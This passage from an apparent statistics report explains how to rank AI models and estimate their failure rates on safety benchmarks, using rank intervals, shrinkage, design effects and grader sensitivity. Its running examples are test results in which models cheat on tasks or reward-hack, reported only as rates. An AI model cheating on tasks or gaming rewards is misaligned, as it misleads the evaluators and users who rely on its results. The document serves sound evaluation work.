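All the methods so far produce an order even if the models are identical. A rank confidence interval instead gives the range of ranks that a model could plausibly hold given the data. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds such intervals from tests between pairs of models. If *a* of the *k* models score significantly lower than a given model and *b* score significantly higher, the interval for its rank, counted from the lowest score, runs from 1 + *a* to *k* − *b*.

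Each model takes part in many tests, so some differences will look significant by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction to allow for this. For a 95% interval among five models, the smallest of a model's four p-values in each direction must be below 0.025/4, the next below 0.025/3, and so on until one is too large.

The table applies this method to the AISI scores, treating all runs as independent. The middle columns use the normal prior from earlier sections.

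| Model | Posterior mean | Expected rank | Probability of the highest true score | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 4.6 | 67% | 3 to 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.1% | 3.9 | 24% | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 3.2 | 8% | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.7% | 2.0 | under 1% | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.8% | 1.4 | under 1% | 1 to 3 |

After a total of 2,375 runs, three of the five models could hold any rank. The intervals are wide partly because they don't use a prior and partly because they are corrected for multiple tests. AISI could probably narrow them by comparing the models task by task, since some tasks lead all the models to cheat and others lead none of them to.

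The width of a model's rank interval also depends on what the evaluator counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They took 100 questions per subject, each in 100 wordings. Every model's interval shrank to a single rank when they treated all 570,000 answers as separate observations. But when they treated each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

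Both sets of intervals are correct. The narrow ones describe the ranking on exactly these questions and wordings, while the wide ones describe the ranking to expect on other subjects of the same kind. Treating each wording as one observation gave intervals almost as narrow as the narrow set, so subjects affected the width much more than wording did. In 27 of the 57 subjects, the test could hardly distinguish the models.

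The same choice arises with unsafe behaviour. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 107 small benchmarks of undesirable agent behaviour from records of real use, with 4,125 test cases in total. Nine frontier models passed between 22.9% and 33.5% of the cases, so adjacent models in the ranking were about 1.3 points apart on average. If the cases were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. But pass rates varied widely by behaviour, averaging 68% where the model had to produce a well-formed tool call and 8% where it had to check something before going on. Someone estimating how the nine models would rank on new kinds of behaviour should treat each behaviour, not each case, as one observation, and would probably find much wider intervals.

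*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) predicts a model's rank on a task it has not taken. The method calculates a rank interval for each task the model has taken, then uses the spread of those intervals to make the prediction. It assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the old ones. Neuhof and Benjamini tested it on MMLU by predicting ranks on 10 subjects from the other 47. They set the guaranteed success rate at only 45% to keep the intervals short, and the predictions met that rate for all 15 models.

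The same paper warns against a popular shortcut, the bootstrap, in which an evaluator resamples the data many times and records how each model's rank varies. In simulations without ties, bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time. When some models had equal true scores, bootstrap coverage fell to 66%, while intervals from pairwise tests stayed at 98%. Two equal models share two positions, and Neuhof and Benjamini count an interval as correct only if it includes both. This strict standard suits a safety table, where several models may be practically equal.

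Another shortcut gives models the same rank when the intervals around their scores overlap, as *Don't Pass@k* does for four mathematics tests. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, so this rule ranks some clearly different models as equal. It can also be inconsistent, because model A's interval may overlap B's and B's may overlap C's even though A's and C's do not overlap.

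Rank intervals can stay wide even with a lot of data. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) drew on a dataset of about 140,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. They ranked ten models separately for ten kinds of prompt. Only two of the 100 intervals covered a single rank. Grok-4 came first on prompts that demanded specific answers, and Amazon's Nova Pro came last on creativity. On coding prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 had an estimated rank of 4 and an interval from 1 to 8.

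In a smaller dataset with five older models, the intervals widened as prompts grew longer, until every model could have had any rank. Some of that widening comes from assuming that a model's appeal changes linearly with prompt length, which makes estimates very uncertain for unusually long prompts.

These studies measured knowledge and human preference, not safety. But the method requires only scores and their standard errors, so evaluators could use it for failure rates.

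### What the intervals add, and when to ignore them

A rank interval can show that the data don't determine the order of the models. Point estimates can't show this, because any five different numbers have an order. The gaps between the estimates are a poor guide to how certain the order is, since noise widens them and shrinkage narrows them.

Intervals also do not show which of the possible ranks is most likely, and a rank does not show how often a model fails. With enough runs, a difference of a tenth of a point between two models can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a difference exceeds a margin that matters in practice. With a margin of two percentage points, the test no longer separated all the models, even with the 570,000 MMLU answers.

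Gu and Koenker also recall an old argument against letting significance tests decide a choice. In 1950, the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur studied how to choose the best of several groups when all the measurements are equally noisy. He found that choosing the group with the best average is always at least as good as first testing for differences and then spreading the choice over all the groups that passed. A company that must pick one of AISI's five models, and cares only about cheating, should pick Claude Mythos Preview even though its interval runs from 1 to 3.

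The intervals become useful when the choice also depends on something other than safety. Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest choosing by cost or speed when the data cannot separate the models. This is sensible if the possible difference is small, but a short test can also fail to detect a large difference. The company should compare the saving with the expected difference in failure rates, which is the gap between the posterior means.

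### Which number to use

The posterior mean is the best single estimate of one model's failure rate, and it should be reported with an interval. GPT-5.4's posterior mean is 13.1%, with a 95% interval of about 10.8% to 15.5% if μ and A are right. A buyer who wants the fewest failures should choose the model with the lowest posterior mean. In the two-model example, that is X, even though X had the worse test result.

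For an order, expected ranks are the natural choice, published with rank intervals so that readers can see which positions are uncertain.

Naming the worst model requires the probability that each model has the highest true score, which can contradict the expected ranks. Suppose a table contains model X and three models with the same posterior distribution as Y. Each of the three is more likely than not to fail more often than X, so X has the best expected rank of the four. Yet X is also the most likely to be the worst, at 27% against 24% for each of the others, because its true score is the most uncertain. For the same reason, it is the most likely to be the best, at 36%. A regulator in this position would learn more from testing X again than from publishing either fact.

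To apply a safety limit, a regulator needs the probability that a model's true score exceeds it. How high that probability must be before the regulator acts depends on how bad each possible mistake is. If clearing an unsafe model is four times as bad as stopping a safe one, the regulator should stop any model whose probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With a limit of 16%, the regulator should stop X, which has a 24% chance of exceeding it, and clear Y, which has a 19% chance. The raw scores also put only X over the limit, but a rule based on them would always fail a model with one unlucky short test. The posterior means and both kinds of constrained estimate put X and Y under the limit, so using them would clear both.

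Constrained and triple-goal estimates are suited to describing the whole group, such as in a chart of how widely failure rates vary across the market. If the models' tests differ in length, the marginal constraint is enough for a chart of all the models together. A chart that compares well-tested models with briefly tested ones needs the conditional constraint, or the difference in test length will look like a difference between the models.

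## Estimating the true spread from a handful of models

Every shrunken or stretched score depends on the true spread, A, which evaluators must estimate from the same few scores they want to correct. For AISI's five models, the estimate was 4.5 squared points, or a standard deviation of 2.1 points between models. An estimate from five scores is very uncertain, and that uncertainty carries over into every score corrected with it.

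### How wide the interval is

If the true scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, so do the observed scores, with variance A + σ². Let S be the sum of the squared distances of the k observed scores from their average. Then S/(A + σ²) follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared standard normal values. For five models this ratio falls between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of tests. In the AISI data S is 26.2, so the 95% interval is

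26.2/11.14 ≤ A + σ² ≤ 26.2/0.484

Subtracting the noise variance of 2.05 leaves A between 0.3 and 52, which puts the true standard deviation between about 0.5 and 7 points. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups of models with the same observed variance. The last two columns assume a mean of 11% and show what the two ends of each interval would imply for a model that scored 14.1% and for a regulator with a limit of 15%.

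| Models | True standard deviation | Reliability (λ) | Posterior mean for a score of 14.1% | Share of models above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 to 7.2 points | 0.13 to 0.96 | 11.4% to 14.0% | 0 to 29% |
| 20 | 1.3 to 3.5 points | 0.46 to 0.85 | 12.4% to 13.6% | 0.1 to 12% |
| 100 | 1.7 to 2.6 points | 0.59 to 0.77 | 12.8% to 13.4% | 1 to 6% |

The AISI data show that the models differ, since five identical models would produce scores this far apart only about 1% of the time. But they give little indication of how much the models differ. A regulator could not tell from them whether almost no models on the market exceed the limit or more than a quarter do. The intervals also assume a bell curve and a correct noise variance. If a few models cheat far more than the rest, the real uncertainty is larger.

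Part of this uncertainty concerns models that AISI did not test. In *Improving the Estimation of Site-Specific Effects and their Distribution in Multisite Trials*, Lee, Che and colleagues (2023) stress the often overlooked distinction between the units in a sample and the population they came from. A standard deviation of 7 points is possible for the population, because five models from a very varied market could happen to lie close together, but the true scores of these five cannot plausibly be so far apart when each observed score has a standard error of only about 1.4 points. A similar calculation for the five models alone gives an interval of about 0.6 to 3.7 points. That is still wide, but there is much less uncertainty about these five models than about the population.

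### When the estimated spread is zero

With only a few models, the subtraction that estimates A can easily give a negative result, which evaluators replace with zero. If the true variance is 4.5, a test of five models with 475 runs each would still give an estimate of zero about 13% of the time. With 100 runs each, that rises to about 40% for five models and is still 16% for twenty. If the five models were identical, the estimate would be zero 59% of the time, so a zero on a short test is only weak evidence that the models are alike.

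When the estimate of A is zero, every posterior mean equals the average score. The variance of the posterior means, M, is then also zero, so the stretch factor √(A/M) becomes 0/0 and cannot restore the differences that shrinkage removed. Jaffe and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by requiring M to be strictly positive. The formula with √λ is still defined, but it gives every model the average score.

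An estimate just above zero is also a problem. If A came out at 0.02, the posterior means would keep only 1% of each score's distance from the average, and the stretch would then multiply that remaining distance by about ten. A slightly different set of runs would change both numbers greatly.

The problem gets worse when evaluators analyse several benchmarks together, because they must estimate a covariance matrix. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015), in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*, warn that with few groups, maximum likelihood often gives a degenerate matrix, such as one with a variance of zero. They recommend adding a prior or a penalty that keeps the estimate away from such matrices.

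### Six ways to handle five scores

Maximum likelihood estimates A as the value that makes the observed scores most probable. When the scores are equally noisy, this means dividing S by k instead of k − 1 before subtracting the noise, so the estimate is smaller than the usual one and is zero more often. An adjusted likelihood method multiplies the likelihood by a function that is zero at A = 0, such as A itself, so the estimate is always above zero.

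A Bayesian evaluator can avoid choosing a single A. Given a prior for A and a flat prior for the mean, the scores make each value of A probable in proportion to

prior(A) × (A + σ²)^(−(k−1)/2) × exp(−S/(2(A + σ²)))

The evaluator calculates the models' posterior means for each possible A, then averages them, weighting each set by the probability of its A. Values of A near zero may be likely, but larger values also have some probability, so the averaged estimates never all shrink to the same score.

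The table compares six methods on the AISI data. The constrained estimates use Ghosh's version for a finite group. The last column shows the weight each method would give a model's own score if the five observed scores had varied exactly as much as expected from noise alone.

| Method | Weight on own score (λ) | GPT-5.4, posterior mean | GPT-5.4, constrained estimate | Weight if observed variance equalled the noise |
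|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.61 | 12.9% | 13.3% | 0 |
| Observed variance minus noise | 0.69 | 13.1% | 13.6% | 0 |
| Flat prior on the standard deviation | 0.73 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 0.40 |
| James and Stein | 0.84 | 13.6% | 14.1% | 0.50 |
| Flat prior on A | 0.85 | 13.6% | 14.1% | 0.66 |
| Adjusted likelihood | 0.87 | 13.7% | 14.1% | 0.71 |

James and Stein's weight of 0.84 and the moment estimate of 0.69 come from the same five scores but suit different purposes. The subtraction gives the right A on average, before negative values are set to zero, but Morris explained that using this A to calculate the weight shrinks scores too much. James and Stein's formula gives the right amount of shrinkage on average but not a sensible A, since working backwards from 0.84 gives a true standard deviation of 3.3 points, more than the 2.6 of the raw scores. An evaluator should therefore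 use James and Stein's weight to shrink scores and the subtraction to report how much models differ.

With a flat prior on A and exactly five equally noisy models, the expected variance of the true scores almost exactly equals the observed variance, so the constrained estimates barely differ from the raw scores. The reason is that a flat prior makes a variance between 100 and 110 as likely as one between 0 and 10, which gives very large spreads so much weight that the posterior mean of A is infinite here.

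A flat prior on the standard deviation is more moderate. Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, shows that it gives a proper posterior when there are more than two units and a finite posterior mean for A when there are more than four. The five models in the AISI data are the fewest that meet both conditions. For these data, the median for the standard deviation is 2.8 points and the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 10 points, which is no narrower than the chi-square interval.

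A prior from earlier tests could narrow the interval, but only if those tests resemble the new one. Gray Swan's reward-hacking scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points, ten times the estimate for AISI's data, although both tests measured cheating. An evaluator without closely comparable tests would do better to report a range for A and check any claim about the group at both ends of that range.

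### Ten New York hospitals

Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, analyze ten New York hospitals that each performed about 550 heart bypass operations in 1992. They gave each hospital a quality score on a scale where the noise variance is 1 and the state average is close to 0. The scores range from −2.15 to 2.05, and their squares sum to 11.62. Ten equally good hospitals would give a total of about 10, so a significance test shows no clear differences. Morris and Lysy note that most doctors would still refuse to believe that all ten are equally good.

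The best hospital's estimate depends heavily on the method. Maximum likelihood keeps 14% of the hospital's score, which gives 0.29. James and Stein's formula keeps 31%, which gives 0.64, and a flat prior on A keeps 43%, which gives 0.88. Stretching these estimates with the square-root formula would give 0.77, 1.14 and 1.34. The relative differences between the methods become smaller but remain, because each method implies a different spread.

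The methods agree more closely when there are more hospitals. With ten hospitals, maximum likelihood kept 14% of the score of a hospital with a noise variance of about 1, and the flat prior kept 43%. When Morris and Lysy analysed all 31 hospitals in the data, the figures were 28% and 35%.

Averaging over A also gives intervals that include the uncertainty about A. This uncertainty matters most for extreme units, whose estimates move furthest when the amount of shrinkage changes. The best hospital's estimate has a standard error of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for a hospital near the average. Morris and Lysy calculated that, for groups of 4, 10 and 20 units with a known common mean, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contain the true value at least 94.5% of the time, whatever the true spread. In the AISI data, the same approach with an estimated mean widens GPT-5.4's interval from 10.8–15.5% to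 about 10.8–16.4%. A flat prior on A can therefore produce reliable intervals for individual units even when it estimates the group's spread poorly.

### Simulations with 25 to 300 sites

The best evidence on constrained estimates in small groups comes from education research. In a multisite trial, researchers run the same experiment in many schools or districts and want to know how the effect varies between them. Lee and colleagues simulated such trials with 25, 50, 75, 100 or 300 sites and an average of 10 to 160 participants per site. The average reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.71, with a mean of 0.25. The true effects followed a bell curve, a mixture of two groups or a skewed distribution with a long tail.

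They compared posterior means, constrained estimates and triple-goal estimates, each with three priors. One prior was a bell curve. The other two were Dirichlet process priors, which allow sites to be grouped into clusters based on the data, and these had different expected numbers of clusters. They simulated 1,500 conditions, with 100 repetitions each.

Posterior means consistently had the smallest error for individual sites. Constrained and triple-goal estimates usually described the distribution of effects better. The choice of method made almost no difference to the ranking. In a simulated trial with 50 sites and a reliability of 0.09, constraining the estimates raised the typical error for a single site by about 40% and lowered the error in the distribution by about a quarter. With 300 sites and a reliability of 0.14, constrained and triple-goal estimates with a bell-curve prior lowered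 the distribution error by about two thirds.

Constrained and triple-goal estimates did worse than posterior means in that same 300-site trial when Lee and colleagues used the prior with a high expected number of clusters. This prior shrank the scores too little, so the stretch was applied to estimates that were already widely spread. Compared with posterior means, the distribution error was about 40% higher for constrained estimates and about 25% higher for triple-goal estimates. An evaluator who stretches scores therefore needs to check the prior as well as the formula.

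Flexible priors also needed many sites. With 25 sites, they never described the distribution significantly better than a bell curve, even when the true effects formed two groups and the reliability was 0.71. With 75 or 100 sites, they did so only when reliability was above about 0.40, and with 300 sites, only when it was above about 0.20. For a safety table with twenty models, there is little reason to use anything more elaborate than a bell curve, unless a bell curve is plainly impossible, as it was for Gray Swan's percentages.

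Adding participants at each site helped more than adding sites. In the two-group population, starting from 25 sites with 10 participants each, quadrupling the number of sites lowered the distribution error of constrained estimates with a bell-curve prior by 44%, while quadrupling the participants per site lowered it by 68%. This is encouraging for AI evaluators, who can run more tests but cannot create more frontier models.

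Even the smallest of these trials had more sites than most safety tables have models. Other research on variation between sites uses even more sites. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (de Chaisemartin and Deeb, 2026) estimates A by the same subtraction of noise, without assuming a bell curve, and applies the method to job counselling in about 200 French employment offices. The average gains in employment were about 2 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the effects across offices was 8 to 9 points. The method is meant for many sites with few people in each, whereas a safety table has few models with many runs each.

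### One number for the whole table

Lee and colleagues summarised how much a trial reveals about its sites with an informativeness index:

I = A/(A + geometric mean of the noise variances)

The geometric mean of k numbers is the k-th root of their product. If every unit has the same noise variance, I equals the reliability. For AISI's five models, I is 0.69.

Lee's October 2026 paper explains that when the noise differs between units, the index averages the logarithms of their reliability odds and converts the result back to a reliability. The odds of a reliability, λ/(1 − λ), equal A/σ², the ratio of signal to noise. This average can hide a unit with low reliability. If AISI had run four models 475 times each and a fifth only 50 times, the index would be 0.58, although the reliability would be 0.69 for each of the four and only 0.19 for the fifth.

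Lee simulated trials with 25, 50 or 100 sites that had the same index but different mixtures of precise and imprecise sites. Compared with equally precise sites, an uneven mixture lowered the error of the posterior means by 14% when the index was 0.05 and raised it by 12% when the index was 0.75. In most comparisons, the plain average of the reliabilities predicted the error better than Lee's measures of unevenness did. Lee recommends publishing the index with that average and a measure of how much the reliabilities vary.

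The new simulations support the same choice of estimate as the older ones. Posterior means had the smallest error for individual sites in all 702 conditions. Constrained estimates described the distribution better than posterior means in 694 conditions, and triple-goal estimates did so in 688. Lee used a bell-curve prior throughout, with a flat prior on the standard deviation. These results support constrained estimates more strongly than the earlier study did, but the smallest number of units simulated was again 25.

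The index is uncertain because it contains A. Lee calculated it for a trial of online courses for students who had failed a class, with 32 combinations of school and subject. For passing the course, the index was 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.81. For credits earned by the fourth year, it was 0.32, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.60. When Lee resampled the students and repeated the analysis, the average index for credits rose to 0.57, for reasons that are unclear. A safety table with five models would usually give a wider interval than these 32 combinations.

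### Can a constrained estimate do worse than the raw score?

If an evaluator knew μ and A, the answer would be no on average over many models. The two limits on the error that Jaffe and colleagues proved cover only this case, and their result for an estimated A holds only as the number of units grows.

James and Stein's guarantee holds for small groups of equally noisy models, but it covers shrunken scores, not scores that have been stretched to restore the spread. Kubokawa and Strawderman note that when the noise varies between units, there is no general proof that empirical Bayes estimates have a smaller exact error than the raw figures for each unit. They add that little is known about such properties for constrained estimates. Their own results apply to a constraint on averages and do not settle the question for a constraint on the variance.

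The average error for five equally noisy models can be calculated directly. Suppose the true variance is 4.5 and the evaluator estimates it by subtraction, as in the AISI example. Constrained estimates then have about 12% less squared error than raw scores, and posterior means about 14% less. If μ and A were known, the reductions would be 25% and 31%. Estimating μ and A from five scores therefore removes about half of the benefit and most of the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of estimate. With only three models and a reliability above about 0.9, constrained estimates have slightly more error than raw scores.

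The error can be much larger if the estimate of A is too high. The adjusted likelihood method estimates the true standard deviation in the AISI data at 3.7 points, because it is designed to choose a good weight for shrinkage. Putting that figure into Jaffe and colleagues' six-step algorithm would stretch GPT-5.4's estimate to 15.4%, well above the 14.1% that AISI observed. Ghosh's version gives 14.1% with the same estimate of A, because it targets the spread of the five models in the table rather than the population's.

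## Getting the noise variance right

An evaluator estimates the true variance A by subtracting the noise variance σ² from the observed variance, so any noise missing from σ² counts as real differences between models. Variance matching then spreads the scores too widely. Testing more models makes the estimate of A more precise but doesn't correct this error.

The design effect is the actual noise variance divided by the variance that independent runs would give. The calculations for AISI's cheating data have so far assumed a design effect of 1. The table shows how much the results depend on that assumption.

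| Design effect | Noise variance | True variance (A) | Reliability (λ) | GPT-5.4, posterior mean | GPT-5.4, constrained estimate | Gap between highest and lowest constrained estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 0.69 | 13.1% | 13.6% | 5.2 points |
| 2 | 4.10 | 2.45 | 0.37 | 12.2% | 12.9% | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 6.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 11.2% | 11.8% | 1.6 points |

At a design effect of 3.2, noise alone would account for all of the observed variance. If an evaluator assumed a design effect of 1 when it was actually 2, the constrained estimates would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with about 1.6 for the models' true scores. If it was actually 3, the published spread would be more than three times the true spread.

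### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

AISI's 475 runs per model probably consist of five attempts at each of 95 tasks. Some tasks tempt a model to cheat more than others, so attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Let T be the number of tasks, m the number of attempts at each, and n = Tm the number of runs. A model fails task t with probability pₜ, and p is the average of these probabilities. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the attempts at a task are:

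ρ = (variance of pₜ across tasks)/(p(1 − p))

It is 0 if the model is equally likely to fail every task, and 1 if it always fails some tasks and never fails the others. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, and the evaluator wants the failure rate over the whole pool, the noise variance is

σ² = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor in the last brackets is the design effect. With five attempts per task, it is 2 when ρ is 0.25 and 3 when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, it is 5, because repeating a task then adds no information, and 475 runs are only as informative as 95 independent ones.

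For a reader interested only in these 95 tasks, the design effect is below 1. If AISI repeated the test on the same tasks, only the outcomes of the attempts would vary, so the last factor becomes 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.25, the reliability of the AISI scores would rise from 0.69 to 0.77. *Don't Pass@k* gives an exact posterior variance for repeated runs on a fixed set of questions, without a normal approximation.

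An evaluator who has the result of every run can estimate the noise for the larger pool without calculating ρ. Let xₜᵢ be 1 if attempt i at task t failed and 0 if it did not, and let y be the overall failure rate. The clustered variance is

σ² = (1/n²) × Σₜ (Σᵢ (xₜᵢ − y))²

The formula adds up the deviations within each task before squaring them, so attempts with similar results increase the total. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) write it in *Position* as the variance for independent runs plus a term for every pair of results from the same task.

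The same formulas apply to different questions from a common source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared sources on a mathematics benchmark that contains many variants of each problem template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

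Clustering matters much less when the questions from one source differ more from each other. On SWE-bench Verified, whose software tasks come from 12 code repositories, the intraclass correlation was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

An evaluator cannot estimate a test's design effect well from that test alone if it has few sources. Qiu resampled whole sources, a common way to allow for clustering, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Intervals widened by a design effect from other data contained the true score 93 to 98% of the time. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems were enough to estimate the design effect for a typical new one. These were capability tests, but a safety evaluator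 could use earlier results in the same way.

### Tasks that every model faces

When all models attempt the same tasks, a set of tasks that happens to elicit more misbehavior than usual raises every score. This shared error cancels when an evaluator compares models. If different tasks elicit misbehavior from different models, which statisticians call a model-by-task interaction, the resulting error does not cancel.

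Suppose a pool contains four kinds of task in equal numbers, and three models have these true failure rates:

| Kind of task | Model P | Model Q | Model R | P minus Q | P minus R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 60% | +10 | −50 |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 20% | +10 | −10 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 0% | +10 | +30 |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 0% | +10 | +70 |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 20% | +10 | +10 |

An evaluator draws 40 tasks at random and gives each model five attempts at each task. The independent-runs formula gives a standard error of 4.3 points for both the gap between P and Q and the gap between P and R. The correct figures are 3.5 points for P and Q, whose gap is the same on every task, and 7.9 points for P and R, whose gap depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator drew.

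To fix this, the evaluator should take the difference between the two models on each task and apply the clustered formula to those differences. Calculating a clustered variance for each model and adding the two gives 6.5 points for both comparisons, which is too much for P and Q and too little for P and R. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. It recommends paired comparisons, which use these per-task differences, because they can greatly reduce the data noise.

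The same reasoning applies to the true spread. A shift shared by all the models adds nothing to the variance between them, so an evaluator who subtracts each model's full clustered variance removes too much. If ρ splits into a part c that the models share and a part d that is specific to each model, the design effect to use when estimating A is roughly

1 − c + (m − 1)d

With five attempts per task, the design effect is 0.75 if c = 0.25 and d = 0, and 2 if c = 0 and d = 0.25. For the AISI data, the reliability would be 0.77 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. We can't tell from the published rates which is closer to the truth.

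Task-level results can. Let yⱼₜ be model j's failure rate on task t. From it, subtract the model's average and the task's average over all the models, then add back the overall average. The remainder rⱼₜ contains the interaction and the chance variation between attempts, but not the shared difficulty. With k models, the noise variance to subtract from the observed variance is

σ² = Σⱼ Σₜ rⱼₜ²/(T(k − 1)(T − 1))

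This is the right noise variance for comparing models, but a regulator with a fixed limit of 15% needs the full clustered variance, because an unusually tempting set of tasks would push every model toward the limit at once.

### Graders and their instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much a safety score depends on the prompt given to the judge model. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then judged every response with 12 different prompts. The prompts all defined harm the same way, but differed in wording, in whether they described the judge as an expert, and in whether the judge had to assess each claim separately.

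DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from wording. Even among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of role, DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

The rankings were fairly stable. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite, averaged 0.89 across pairs of prompts. With six models, two prompts typically disagreed about the order of one pair of models out of 15. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate and MiniMax M2 the lowest under all 12 prompts.

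But the spread changed greatly with the prompt. Calculated from the rates Zhang reports, the standard deviation between the six models was 4.5 points under the most lenient prompt and 13.3 points under the strictest. Both figures describe the same responses, so the models' randomness cannot explain the difference. An evaluator who matched the variance under the strictest prompt would publish a spread about three times as large as one who used the most lenient, even though their rankings might be nearly the same.

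Zhang's results cover every combination of model and prompt, so shared shifts can be separated from model-specific ones, as with tasks. The shifts shared by all six models have a standard deviation of about 4.0 points, and those specific to one model have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Averaging over 12 prompts would reduce the model-specific standard deviation to about one point.

The type of request also mattered. The rate of harmful responses changed by up to 39.6 points for requests about copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful, but by only 3.5 points for cybercrime. It did not change for harassment, because the judge never found a harmful response. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the study cannot show which prompt was most accurate.

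Ambiguous responses cause a similar problem. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small language models on benchmarks whose graders could label a response safe, harmful or ambiguous. They recalculated the rankings with the ambiguous responses counted as safe, counted as harmful, counted as something in between, or left out. For 16 of the models, they also compared two graders on HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that Zhang used.

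One grader called 55% of the HarmBench responses ambiguous, and the average model's rank varied by 7.4 places depending on how the ambiguous ones were counted. The other grader called 47% ambiguous, and ranks varied by 4.5 places. On a simpler test with few ambiguous responses, ranks varied by only about one place.

These labels followed a pattern. Models trained to follow instructions had fewer ambiguous responses, and rambling or incoherent responses were more likely to receive the label. A classifier trained on 20 of the models predicted which responses from the other six were ambiguous, with a balanced accuracy of 80% on one benchmark and 83% on HarmBench. Guessing would give 50% on either. Shaik and colleagues report that larger models gave far fewer ambiguous responses on AirBench, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, so the problem is probably smaller for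 frontier models.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

A grader that makes independent random mistakes adds no noise beyond the usual formula, because each label is still 1 with some fixed probability. But its mistakes narrow the measured differences between models. If a grader misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable runs, true failure rates of 8% and 14% appear as 11.0% and 15.5%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.5, however many runs are graded.

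Mistakes that favour particular models can widen the spread instead. Let τ be the failure rate a reader really wants to know, averaged over reasonable prompts and graders. Let b be the amount by which the chosen prompt and grader shift one model's rate. The test measures θ = τ + b, so the spread it estimates is

A = Var(τ) + Var(b) + 2Cov(τ, b)

More runs bring the reliability closer to 1 but leave the shifts b unchanged. In the AISI data, if these shifts had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and were unrelated to τ, they would make up half of the estimated true variance. Shrinkage would preserve them as if they were real differences between the models, and variance matching would restore their full spread.

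Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, found such shifts in tests of capability. They gave seven open models eight kinds of task, in the benchmark's original wording and in many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over the rewordings, by up to 15 points in either direction. On a rhyming task, the original wording made one Llama model look worse than it was, and a Qwen model and a Gemma model look better.

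They also prove that a benchmark with one fixed wording cannot reveal the shift. Adding some amount to a model's true ability and subtracting the same amount from the effect of the wording leaves the expected results unchanged, so no shrinkage method that uses only those results can detect the shift. To find it, an evaluator has to vary the wording or the grader, or check some of the labels by hand.

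### Short tests and rates near zero

Even with independent runs and a perfect grader, the usual standard error can be badly wrong on a short test. If a model has no failures, its estimated standard error is zero, so the usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, drawing the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The error is larger for rare failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of having no failures in 100 runs, so its interval would contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

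They recommend two alternatives for a single model with independent questions. The Wilson interval calculates the noise at each possible true rate instead of at the observed one, and keeps every rate p for which

|y − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior and uses the resulting beta distribution. For a model with no failures in 50 runs, the Bayesian and Wilson methods both put the upper limit at about 7%. One failure in 140 runs is roughly the record of GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test. For that result, the usual interval runs from −0.7% to 2.1%, and the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 3.9%.

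Clustered standard errors also fail on short tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with related questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. They generated the data from that same model, which gave it an advantage.

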